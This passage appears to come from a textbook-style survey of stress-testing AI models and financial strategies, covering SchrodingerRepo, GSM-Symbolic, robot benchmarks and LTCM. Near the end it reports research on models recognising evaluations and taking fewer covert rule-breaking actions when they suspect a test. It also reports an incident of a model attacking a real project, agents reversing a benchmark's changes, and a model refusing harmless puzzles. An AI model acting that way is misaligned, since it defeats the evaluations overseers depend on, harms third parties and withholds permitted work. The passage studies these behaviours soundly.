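A changed item can be harder for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. To check for this, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their datasets, with nobody answering items they had written. On film reviews, the edits barely changed human accuracy (94.3% before, 93.9% after), while the model's fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On a reading test called Quoref, human scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's loss may come from harder questions.

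Changes to code can also make a model fail simply because the result looks strange. To reduce this risk, *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a test of program repair, uses a language model to suggest new names that a developer might plausibly have chosen. Other tests deliberately make the task harder. *RepoMirage* (2026) changes code projects so that an agent has to piece together more context to fix the same bug. A drop in score on such a test is evidence about the model's ability to piece together context, but it does not show that the model had relied on superficial features.

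A small drop in score also needs an explanation. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied tests in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models keep much of their accuracy on these tests even with all the nouns removed or the words shuffled, though such changes should make many of the questions unanswerable. The researchers wrote 368 new items that no model could have seen, and concluded that the models were using shortcuts in the benchmarks rather than remembering answers, so the stable scores were a sign of a fault in the tests.

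### Measuring the effect

Suppose a model answers 200 maths problems and a reworded version of each. It then answers the reworded versions twice more so the tester can see how reliable it is.

| Problems | Number | Right on both versions | Right only on original | Right only on reworded | Wrong on both | Reworded version right in all 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 150 | 120 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 114 |
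| Long | 50 | 25 | 12 | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 145 | 22 | 8 | 25 | 134 |

The average drop is 7 points. The model gets 167 of the original problems right (83.5%) and 153 of the reworded ones (76.5%).

The model's result flips on 30 of the 200 problems, or 15%. This is more than twice the 7-point drop in average score, because the 8 gains cancel out 8 of the 22 losses. But flips also happen by chance. If a model solves a problem half the time, its results on two runs will differ half the time even with identical wording. A tester should therefore also run the original problems twice to see how many flips occur without any change.

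The model's worst-group accuracy is 54%, its score on the reworded long problems. It scored 74% on the original versions of those problems. Rewording the short problems lowered its score only from 87% to 84%, so the average hid a serious weakness on long ones. But the test had only 50 long problems, so the 95% confidence interval around the 54% runs from about 40% to 68%. A tester who compares many small groups and reports the worst will also tend to exaggerate the problem, just as picking the best of many models tends to overstate how good it is.

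The model solved 134 problems (67%) on all three runs. This figure matters to anyone who wants to leave the model to work unattended. If the model had the same 76.5% chance of solving every problem, it would solve only 45% of them three times in a row. The actual figure is higher because the model solves some problems reliably and others rarely.

McNemar's test (1947), a paired significance test, uses only the 30 problems that flipped. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it for comparing two classifiers. If rewording made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would then occur about 1.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the tester had treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of problems, the figure would have been about 8%, which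 is not significant by the usual standard.

### A weak model has little to lose

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25% before and after any change, so its average drop is zero even though it isn't robust.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ran into a milder version of this problem. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 23.9% for the newer ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also made fewer mistakes on corrupted photographs. But when they measured how much corruption raised each network's error rate, they found almost no progress from older to newer designs.

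*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict where road users will be a few seconds later, and compares each model with two references. The researchers divided about 45,000 traffic scenes in three ways, each time holding out an unusual 15% for testing. One division holds out the scenes that are riskiest for the self-driving car, and another holds out unusual road layouts. The third holds out the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users and then removes those road users, which should not affect a good prediction.

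A model's quality score compares it with a naive model that sees only the car's own past movements, without a map or other traffic. Its stability score compares it with the same design trained and tested on a random division of the scenes. Both use the formula

score = √[(reference error ÷ model error on familiar scenes) × (reference error ÷ model error on held-out scenes)]

A score above 1 means the model did better than its reference. The table gives the errors, in metres, of the naive model and the AutoBot model at the end of the predicted path, in the test that removes irrelevant road users.

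| Model | Random division, familiar | Random division, held out | Shifted division, familiar | Shifted division, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.56 | 10.69 | 11.36 | 12.76 |
| AutoBot | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.63 | 3.34 |

In the shifted division, AutoBot's error is 27% higher on held-out scenes than on familiar ones, and the naive model's is 12% higher. On this measure, AutoBot's stability is √(2.52/2.63 × 2.50/3.34), or 0.85, and the naive model's is 0.88. But AutoBot's quality is √(11.36/2.63 × 12.76/3.34), or 4.1, so the naive model, though slightly more stable, makes errors about four times as large as AutoBot's.

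Navarro and colleagues average each model's stability and quality scores over five error measures and all three shifts. The two resulting rankings are almost the reverse of each other. The naive model ranks first on stability but last on quality, while AutoBot ranks second on quality but last on stability.

The stability score also depends on how hard the held-out scenes are. On unusual road layouts, the naive model scored 1.19, which seems to mean the shift helped it. Most of those scenes were long, straight roads, where a car's past movements are a good guide to where it will go next. The researchers trained each model only once per division, so small differences between models could come from chance in training.

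### SchrodingerRepo

Chen and colleagues found signs that models remembered many of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They built SchrodingerRepo to measure how much coding agents depend on familiar code. The skill being tested is fixing a reported bug in a large project. Changing the project's names and layout should make little difference to an agent with that skill, as long as the program behaves the same way. SchrodingerRepo changes a task at four levels.

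1. **The bug report.** A language model rewords the report, and a second one checks that no necessary detail is missing. An engineer then reviews the result.
2. **Names.** Files, functions and classes get new names, consistently across the project. `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for example, and "Query" would then become "Ledger" in other names too. The real project stays as it was. A translator shows the agent the new names and converts its commands back into the old ones.
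3. **Order.** A program shuffles the functions and classes within a file, except where one has to come before another for the code to run.
4. **Code.** A language model rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that does the same thing, including the bug.

To save computing costs, the changes to order and code apply only to the parts of the project that the real fix involves.

Human reviewers checked 100 random tasks at each level. For the changes to order and code, the researchers also ran the project's tests. They kept a changed version only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. These results are good evidence that the task stayed the same, though tests can miss a change in behaviour. The researchers randomly generated three versions of each task and averaged the results.

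| Model | Original | All four changes | Drop in points | Report only | Names only | Order only | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | – | – | – | – |

The drops range from 6.0 to 14.4 points, but the largest, for the Gemini model, is not comparable with the others. To save money, the researchers tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, where disguising the tasks should have the most effect.

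Renaming alone accounts for most of the drop in the three models with separate results. For DeepSeek, it lowers the score as much as all four changes together. Rewording the bug report had very little effect, which is consistent with *Brittlebench* (2026), where paraphrases by a language model also lowered scores comparatively little.

The agents took many more actions on the disguised projects. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100, and it used over 80% of the extra actions to find its way around the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to submit the same patch.

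### Did the disguise make the tasks harder?

Renaming could lower scores by stopping a model from recognising a project it remembers, but it also removes information. The name `QuerySet` suggests a set of database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. A programmer who had never seen Django would probably find the renamed version harder too.

A model may score lower on disguised tasks because it had memorised the original solutions or because the disguise makes the tasks harder. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, so the model could not have memorised their solutions. It scored 17.27% with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise does not make tasks harder to solve.

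That score represents only 19 solved tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about 24% fewer tasks when they were disguised. If greater difficulty caused that entire loss, the same proportional loss on the newer tasks would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, a 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 10. Pairing the results would narrow the interval, but that requires knowing which tasks changed between solved and unsolved. The control therefore makes a very large increase in difficulty unlikely but cannot rule out a moderate one. It also covers only one of the four models.

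The number of actions the agent took is better evidence for the researchers' view. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise raised GPT-5.4-mini's average by 76%, compared with 8% on the newer tasks. If unhelpful names were the main problem, they should have slowed the agent down on both sets of tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the agent failed most of the newer tasks and may have given up on them early. A stronger control would use several hundred new tasks and several models, and would also time programmers who don't know the projects.

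Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that guarded better against chance, in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*. They used 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, so that a drop in performance could show. Each agent tried every original task 20 times and 20 randomly changed versions of it once each. The changes included swapping the two branches of a condition, adding unused code and renaming local variables, but not renaming files or classes.

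Testing four models with two agent programs on two benchmarks gave 16 comparisons. The success rate fell in 13 of them, by up to 6.7 points, and 6 of those drops were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16, so at least some of the effect is real. But the effect was uneven, with three tasks accounting for about two-thirds of the largest drop. On SWE-bench Verified, the model Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with one agent program and 5.2 with the other, so these results do not support a single ranking of models by robustness.

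The drops were mostly smaller than with SchrodingerRepo. That fits the idea that file and class names matter most, although the two studies also used different models and tasks. In *Reveree*, a study of agents that analyse compiled programs, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) renamed or paraphrased the challenges and found that the agents still solved most of those they had solved before. The effect of a disguise seems to depend on both the task and what is changed.

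Mahmud and colleagues also found that agents can undo a stress test. One agent looked through a project's history, found the test's changes and reversed them before fixing the bug. Agents did this often until the researchers limited how many files some of the changes could affect. A small drop in score may therefore mean that the agent reversed the changes, and a tester has to read some of the agent's work to find out.

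### When developers train for the stress test

Once a stress test is public, developers can train models on the same kinds of change. Its scores can then mislead in the same way as the original benchmark's. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on ImageNet-C's corruptions, but allowed them to alter the training images in other ways.

A stress test should use corruptions that look different from any image alterations used in training, so excluding only the exact corruptions from training is not enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. The classifiers got better at handling motion blur, which they had never trained on, because the overlaid copies look blurred.

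To see how far such gains extend, the researchers made ten new corruptions that were as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severity so that a network with standard training would have about the same error rate on both sets. They then tested networks that had been trained on altered images to improve robustness.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions |
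|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix combines many simple alterations. The two methods looked equally good on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian lowered the error by 8.8 points there but by 1.1 points on the new corruptions, while AugMix kept more than half of its gain. Because Mintun and colleagues chose the new corruptions to be unlike the old ones, the results probably understate how well the methods would cope with a typical new corruption.

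Similar things happen with text. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports that training on altered programming tasks raises scores on altered tests. But in *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that training a security filter on specially written harmless texts nearly eliminated its false alarms on similar texts. Most of its false alarms on harmless texts from other sources remained.

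A stress test can vary its changes so that a model cannot memorise them. SchrodingerRepo, for example, can generate new names for a disguised project on every run. Developers could still train a model on thousands of projects with random names. Learning to handle any names would be useful, but the model's score would no longer be good evidence of how it handles other changes.

Testers can also withhold whole kinds of change. Mintun and colleagues suggest dividing corruptions the way researchers divide data, with some kinds for development and others for the final test. The withheld kinds must differ substantially from those used in development. ImageNet-C came with four extra corruptions for development, but they consider these too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. Because there are so few kinds to divide, developers who repeatedly see scores on the withheld ones could soon overfit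 to those too.

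## What stress tests have found in current AI models

One of the best-known stress tests of language models uses school maths. Its results led to a long dispute over whether the models had failed to reason or the test had become harder. Researchers have since repeated the test on newer models.

### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could still solve GSM8K problems after small changes. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and added rules to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions.

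Another version of the test adds a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The question adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause as well |
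|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in a question affected scores less than changing the numbers. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered the scores of all 25 models, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the clause usually did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the steps of solutions in their training data.

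The team also added clauses that did affect the answer. When questions had two such clauses added, Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94.0%. These questions take more steps to solve, so lower scores on them are weaker evidence of fragility.

### Chance and larger numbers

A score of 88% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.2 points, so many of the drops from new names and numbers could be due to chance. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each of the 25 models separately and found that only 3 did significantly worse with new names and numbers, while one did significantly better. All 25 did significantly worse with the irrelevant clause.

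Mirzadeh and colleagues replied with their own statistical test, in which most of the drops were significant. The test compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original had no uncertainty. They acknowledge that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, and say that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

The new questions also tend to have larger numbers. In one original problem a child has 62 toys, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500. ICLR Blogposts estimated the effect from Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on plain addition. The model would get all three sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original, and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template.

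In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Eight models' scores changed significantly, compared with about one expected by chance. For four of the eight, the effect was no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers in the questions. The other 12 models may have had small drops that the test could not detect.

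Długosz and colleagues argue that mistakes in arithmetic should not count as failures of reasoning. One model, phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop in performance when it wrote a program to do the calculations. This is a fair objection to the claim that models cannot reason, but arithmetic mistakes still matter to someone who relies on the model without a calculator.

### Was the irrelevant clause irrelevant?

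The statistical objections do not explain the much larger drops from the added clause. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun, suggests that many such clauses are ambiguous. Apple had not released its own clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. Before further filtering, the rerun closely reproduced the original drop.

GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and classified only 117 as irrelevant. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points on the questions containing those 117, and none of the losses was significant. One clause it rejected said that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets had later been ruled two-pointers, which would plausibly change the answer. One it classified as irrelevant mentioned unpaid leave in a month the question did not ask about.

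GPT-4o had lost about 32 points in the original study, so better models cannot explain why the drop almost vanished here. The choice of clauses must matter. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of several points, and using a language model as the judge is somewhat circular, because it may label a clause ambiguous only because such clauses mislead language models. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected a clause that gave last month's sale price, which most people would probably ignore. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the clauses and kept about 36%, and the drops were still not significant.

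Some of the original errors are hard to justify. In one question, a boy buys school supplies at today's prices, and the added clause says that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview wrongly took 10% off the bill.

### Newer models on altered maths

Recent models lose little accuracy when only names and numbers change. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems from GSM-Symbolic. When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%. It solved 18 problems only in the original version and 5 only in the changed one. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time, although the true figure is higher because the problems come from only 100 templates. The drop was no smaller when the model wrote code, at 1.4 to 1.7 points.

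*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found an average drop of 2.4 points on GSM-Symbolic across 14 model settings. For GPT-5.1, the drop was 2.2 points with minimal reasoning and 5.2 with medium reasoning. The researchers also rewrote the stories in the problems while trying to keep the calculations the same, for example by changing an infection into a rumour. When they combined these rewrites with GSM-Symbolic's changes, the average drop rose to 8.3 points.

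That larger figure partly reflects harder questions, because the researchers filtered out many variants that three other models had all solved, and some rewrites added steps. In one rewrite, a man takes $1,100 to a shop and spends all but $11. In another version of the same problem, on which models often did worse, a woman "spent $1100" and has 1% of her money left. The intended answer assumes that she started with $1,100, but the wording literally means that she spent $1,100 on her shopping, which gives a different answer. Human reviewers had approved the published questions, so even a careful check can miss a changed meaning.

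*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger drops for three open-weight models. Their accuracy on GSM8K problems fell by 12 to 26 points when a program replaced the numbers with other small ones. But the researchers altered only problems that a model had already solved. The models probably solved some of these by luck, so accuracy would fall somewhat on a second attempt even with the original numbers. Errors in the automatic rewriting could also lower scores, although the researchers audited the results. On two sets of simpler problems, accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

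### The Robust Reasoning Benchmark

The gap between leading and open-weight models is wider when the text itself is scrambled. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They reversed words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. In nearly every case they told the model how to undo the change, and the mathematics stayed the same.

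| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped mostly because it refused to solve problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Refusing to solve a harmless problem is a failure, but it isn't evidence that the model is bad at mathematics.

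The open-weight models did fairly well when the changes only replaced words. They failed mainly when they had to reassemble text from separate letters. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, so scrambled letters are unusually hard for them. The test also counted an answer as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, so a model that needed a long time to unscramble a problem could run out of space before solving it.

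In a more natural test, researchers gave models several ordinary competition problems in one request and graded only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell for all the open-weight models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the leading commercial models held up better. The models didn't have to unscramble anything in this test, so the result is better evidence that long earlier work can interfere with solving a new problem.

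*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on altered versions of the 100 original problems from GSM-Symbolic. There were 4,473 altered versions, at increasing levels of severity. The stronger models handled rewording, typing errors and new layouts well. All four did badly when extra text contradicted the original instructions. They also tended to calculate an answer to questions with an impossible premise instead of pointing out the problem. Answering these impossible questions is clearer evidence of a fault, because when instructions conflict, it is not always obvious which one the user wants the model to follow.

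### The Illusion of Thinking

In 2025 several of the same Apple researchers reported a more severe failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. The paper tested models on puzzles that can be made steadily larger, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Models that reason at length before answering did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The researchers concluded that these models have a basic limit on their ability to reason.

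Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected to the length of the answers the test required. Solving a puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs, and the models had to list every move. At ten tokens per move, that is over 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write one.

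In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river under rules about who could be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but models were still marked wrong for failing to solve those versions. Lawsen wrote the reply partly as a joke, with help from Claude, and some of its calculations were wrong, but this objection is mathematically correct.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in smaller stages. Eight discs take only 255 moves, so the length limit does not explain this failure.

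A model's score can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It would complete a six-disc puzzle, which takes 63 moves, 53% of the time, but an eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, only 8% of the time. The remaining result is evidence that the models of 2025 had trouble carrying out long procedures without a slip, but it doesn't show that they couldn't work out the procedure.

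### Medical questions

High scores on medical exams can also depend on features of the questions. Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer in 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers". The accuracy of six models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points, and the models built for reasoning lost the least.

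This change makes the questions harder for people too. In the original version, a doctor who recognises the right diagnosis can choose it immediately, but in the new version they have to be confident that every other option is wrong. The drop in scores therefore reflects both the loss of familiar cues and the added difficulty, and separating the two would require doctors' scores on the same questions.

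*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), by Gu, Fu and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks. Many of the benchmark questions include images such as scans. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the image, and sometimes changed their answers after trivial edits such as reordering the options.

If a model can answer a question correctly without the image, the question is a poor test of reading scans. This is not always a sign of a poor model, since the written symptoms may be enough for a doctor as well. The researchers also swapped some images for ones that matched a different option, and accuracy fell sharply. This is stronger evidence against the models because they had the information they needed to find the new right answer. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the size of the drops may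 be out of date.

### Robots in changed surroundings

Recent stress tests in robotics have found large drops in performance. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) builds on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which a small model that could not read instructions came close to the best scores. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies (programs that control a robot) on eight tasks with 42 kinds of change. Static changes, such as a moved camera or object, are in place before the robot starts. Others happen while it is working, such as an obstacle blocking its path.

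| Policy | Normal conditions | Static changes | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

Across all 17 policies, success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% in normal conditions and from 33.9% to 71.2% after static changes. FastWAM fell from second place in normal conditions to a tie for tenth after static changes, mainly because it succeeded only 5.2% of the time when the change affected what the robot could see.

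These averages hide some large differences between policies. On the one static change to how the robot carries out its actions, 15 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time, while the other two succeeded 71.7% and 86.7% of the time. A buyer would learn more from separate results for the changes a robot is likely to meet than from the average.

Most policies did well with reworded instructions, but they may have ignored the instructions, since a policy that always makes the same movements would do equally well whatever the wording. In other trials, policies made nearly the same movements when the instruction consisted of meaningless symbols, and still tried to grasp an object that was no longer there.

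Five policies succeeded about 70% to 99% of the time under either of two static changes alone, but only 9% to 13% of the time when both changes occurred together. If the two changes caused failures independently, success should have stayed above 60%. The policies may need at least one of the two conditions to be normal, but the similarity of their scores could also mean that most of the combined tasks are barely possible.

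There is good evidence that the task remained possible under some single changes. The researchers trained π0.5 further on eight other tasks, with ten demonstrations of each, covering five kinds of change. Its success rate with an obstacle in the way then rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, so the task was possible and the earlier failures reflected what the policy had learned. When the camera had moved, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

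### Succeeding every time

An agent can also fail when nobody has deliberately changed the task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) measured this with *τ-bench*, in which an agent must help a simulated customer while following a company's rules. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but it completed fewer than 25% of them on all eight attempts.

If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been only about 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. Part of the variation came from the simulated customer, a second language model that worded its requests differently each time. Real customers also vary their wording, so a company would still need to know about this variation.

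Success rates have risen a great deal since GPT-4o, but consistency seems to have improved more slowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### Which drops survive the objections

Critics of stress tests object that some changes are unnatural, that people would also struggle with them, and that the altered items may be harder. How much an unnatural change matters depends on what the test is meant to show. People don't normally send chatbots homework written in a zigzag, so Qwen3-30B's 47% drop is a poor predictor of its performance in ordinary use, though it does reveal a weakness in handling separate letters. Moving objects is a more realistic test for a kitchen robot, because people often move things in real kitchens.

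Comparisons with people are harder to settle because they require people's scores on the same altered items. A person would probably make a few more mistakes with larger numbers, as the models did. It is much less likely that a person would reach for an object that is not there.

The small losses on altered school maths problems are evidence about models' arithmetic and consistency, but they do not show that language models cannot reason. Adding irrelevant clauses exposed some real errors, but the originally reported drop of over 65 points for the worst model does not reliably measure how easily irrelevant facts mislead a model. The robots' losses are the most convincing result, because they are large, occur under plausible changes, and in at least one case almost disappear after suitable training. Failures on repeated runs are also hard to dismiss, because the task is no harder on the eighth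 attempt than on the first.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing.

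Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that recognising a test can change what a model does. They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and altered the models' written reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested. Models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of being tested, and more when they were less aware.

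The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a security test that July in which a Claude model took harmful actions against a real software project. When the institute replayed the situation, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, uninvolved person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Their results could have improved because they behave better in general, or because they behave better when they suspect a test.

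A model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. An ordinary stress test cannot remove this distribution shift, because the test itself causes it. The shift is probably less of a problem for measuring ability, since a model cannot solve a hard problem just by noticing that it is being tested, although it could deliberately do worse. It is more serious for tests of honesty or obedience to rules, where the model can choose how to act. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and compare the results with records of real use, but a model may still notice clues that they missed.

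## Fragile models and stress testing in finance

A trading strategy can fail even if its backtest was honest and its past profits were real. The market may change, other investors may crowd into the same trades, or borrowed money may turn a small loss into a ruinous one. Banks and their supervisors use stress tests to look for such weaknesses, and they have argued for years about how severe the tests should be and how much about them to publish.

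### When a real pattern stops working

For most of the two decades before 2022, US government bonds tended to gain value when shares fell. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, usually cut interest rates in recessions, which raised the value of existing bonds because new ones paid less. Many investors held both shares and bonds so that one would cushion losses on the other. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation, and both shares and bonds fell. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about 18% including dividends, and a broad index of US bonds lost about 13%.

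The old relation failed because it depended on low inflation, which had lasted through nearly all of the data. Overfitting does not explain the failure, since the relation had a clear cause and a long record. A lasting change in such conditions is called a regime change. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, warn that a model may have learned only from calm markets, or from years with different regulations. Training only on recent data reduces this risk but leaves the model much less to learn from.

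A regime change is also hard to tell from bad luck. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 earns less than the risk-free rate in about 31% of years, and in both of two consecutive years about 10% of the time. An investor who drops every strategy after a bad year will lose many good ones, but waiting for statistical proof may take a decade.

Popularity can make a strategy fragile too. Investors who rely on the same pattern tend to own the same assets, so when one of them has to sell in a hurry, the others also lose money. Borrowing makes such forced sales more likely. A fund that has $5 billion of its own and borrows $120 billion holds assets worth 25 times its capital. If those assets lose 2% of their value, the fund loses $2.5 billion, half its capital, and its remaining assets are worth 49 times its remaining capital. To get back to 25 times, it has to sell $60 billion of assets,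 which pushes prices down further.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund for institutions and wealthy investors), was in a similar position in 1998. Its partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who had won the Nobel prize in economics the year before. Many of its trades were bets that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together. According to a 1999 report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of US regulators, LTCM began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital. By the end of August it had lost over half of that capital but held more than $125 billion of assets.

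On August 17, 1998, Russia defaulted on some of its government bonds. Investors around the world moved their money into the safest bonds, so prices that LTCM expected to converge moved further apart. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) describe the spiral that followed. Lenders demanded more collateral, funds had to sell bonds that few people wanted, the sales caused new losses, and lenders demanded more collateral again. LTCM lost $550 million on August 21 alone.

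In late September, 14 banks and brokers put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund, after talks organised by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They later wound it down at a profit. Many of the bets were probably sound, but LTCM had borrowed too much to hold them until they paid off.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of August 6, 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative hedge funds suddenly lost large sums on US shares. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. Share i gets the weight

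wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/N

where Rᵢ is its return the day before and Rₘ is the average return of all N shares. The bets for and against are equal in size, so a general rise or fall in the market should make little difference.

Researchers had proposed this strategy by 1990, so its simulated profits from 1995 to 2007 were not an accident of the data its inventors had used. The strategy made money in every one of those years, before trading costs, but its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006, while the money in such funds grew. Funds had to borrow to keep earning what they had in 1998. Khandani and Lo measure leverage as the total of a fund's bets for and against, divided by its capital. By this measure, a fund that borrows nothing has a leverage of 2, and a fund needed a leverage of about 8 in 2006 to match the 1998 return.

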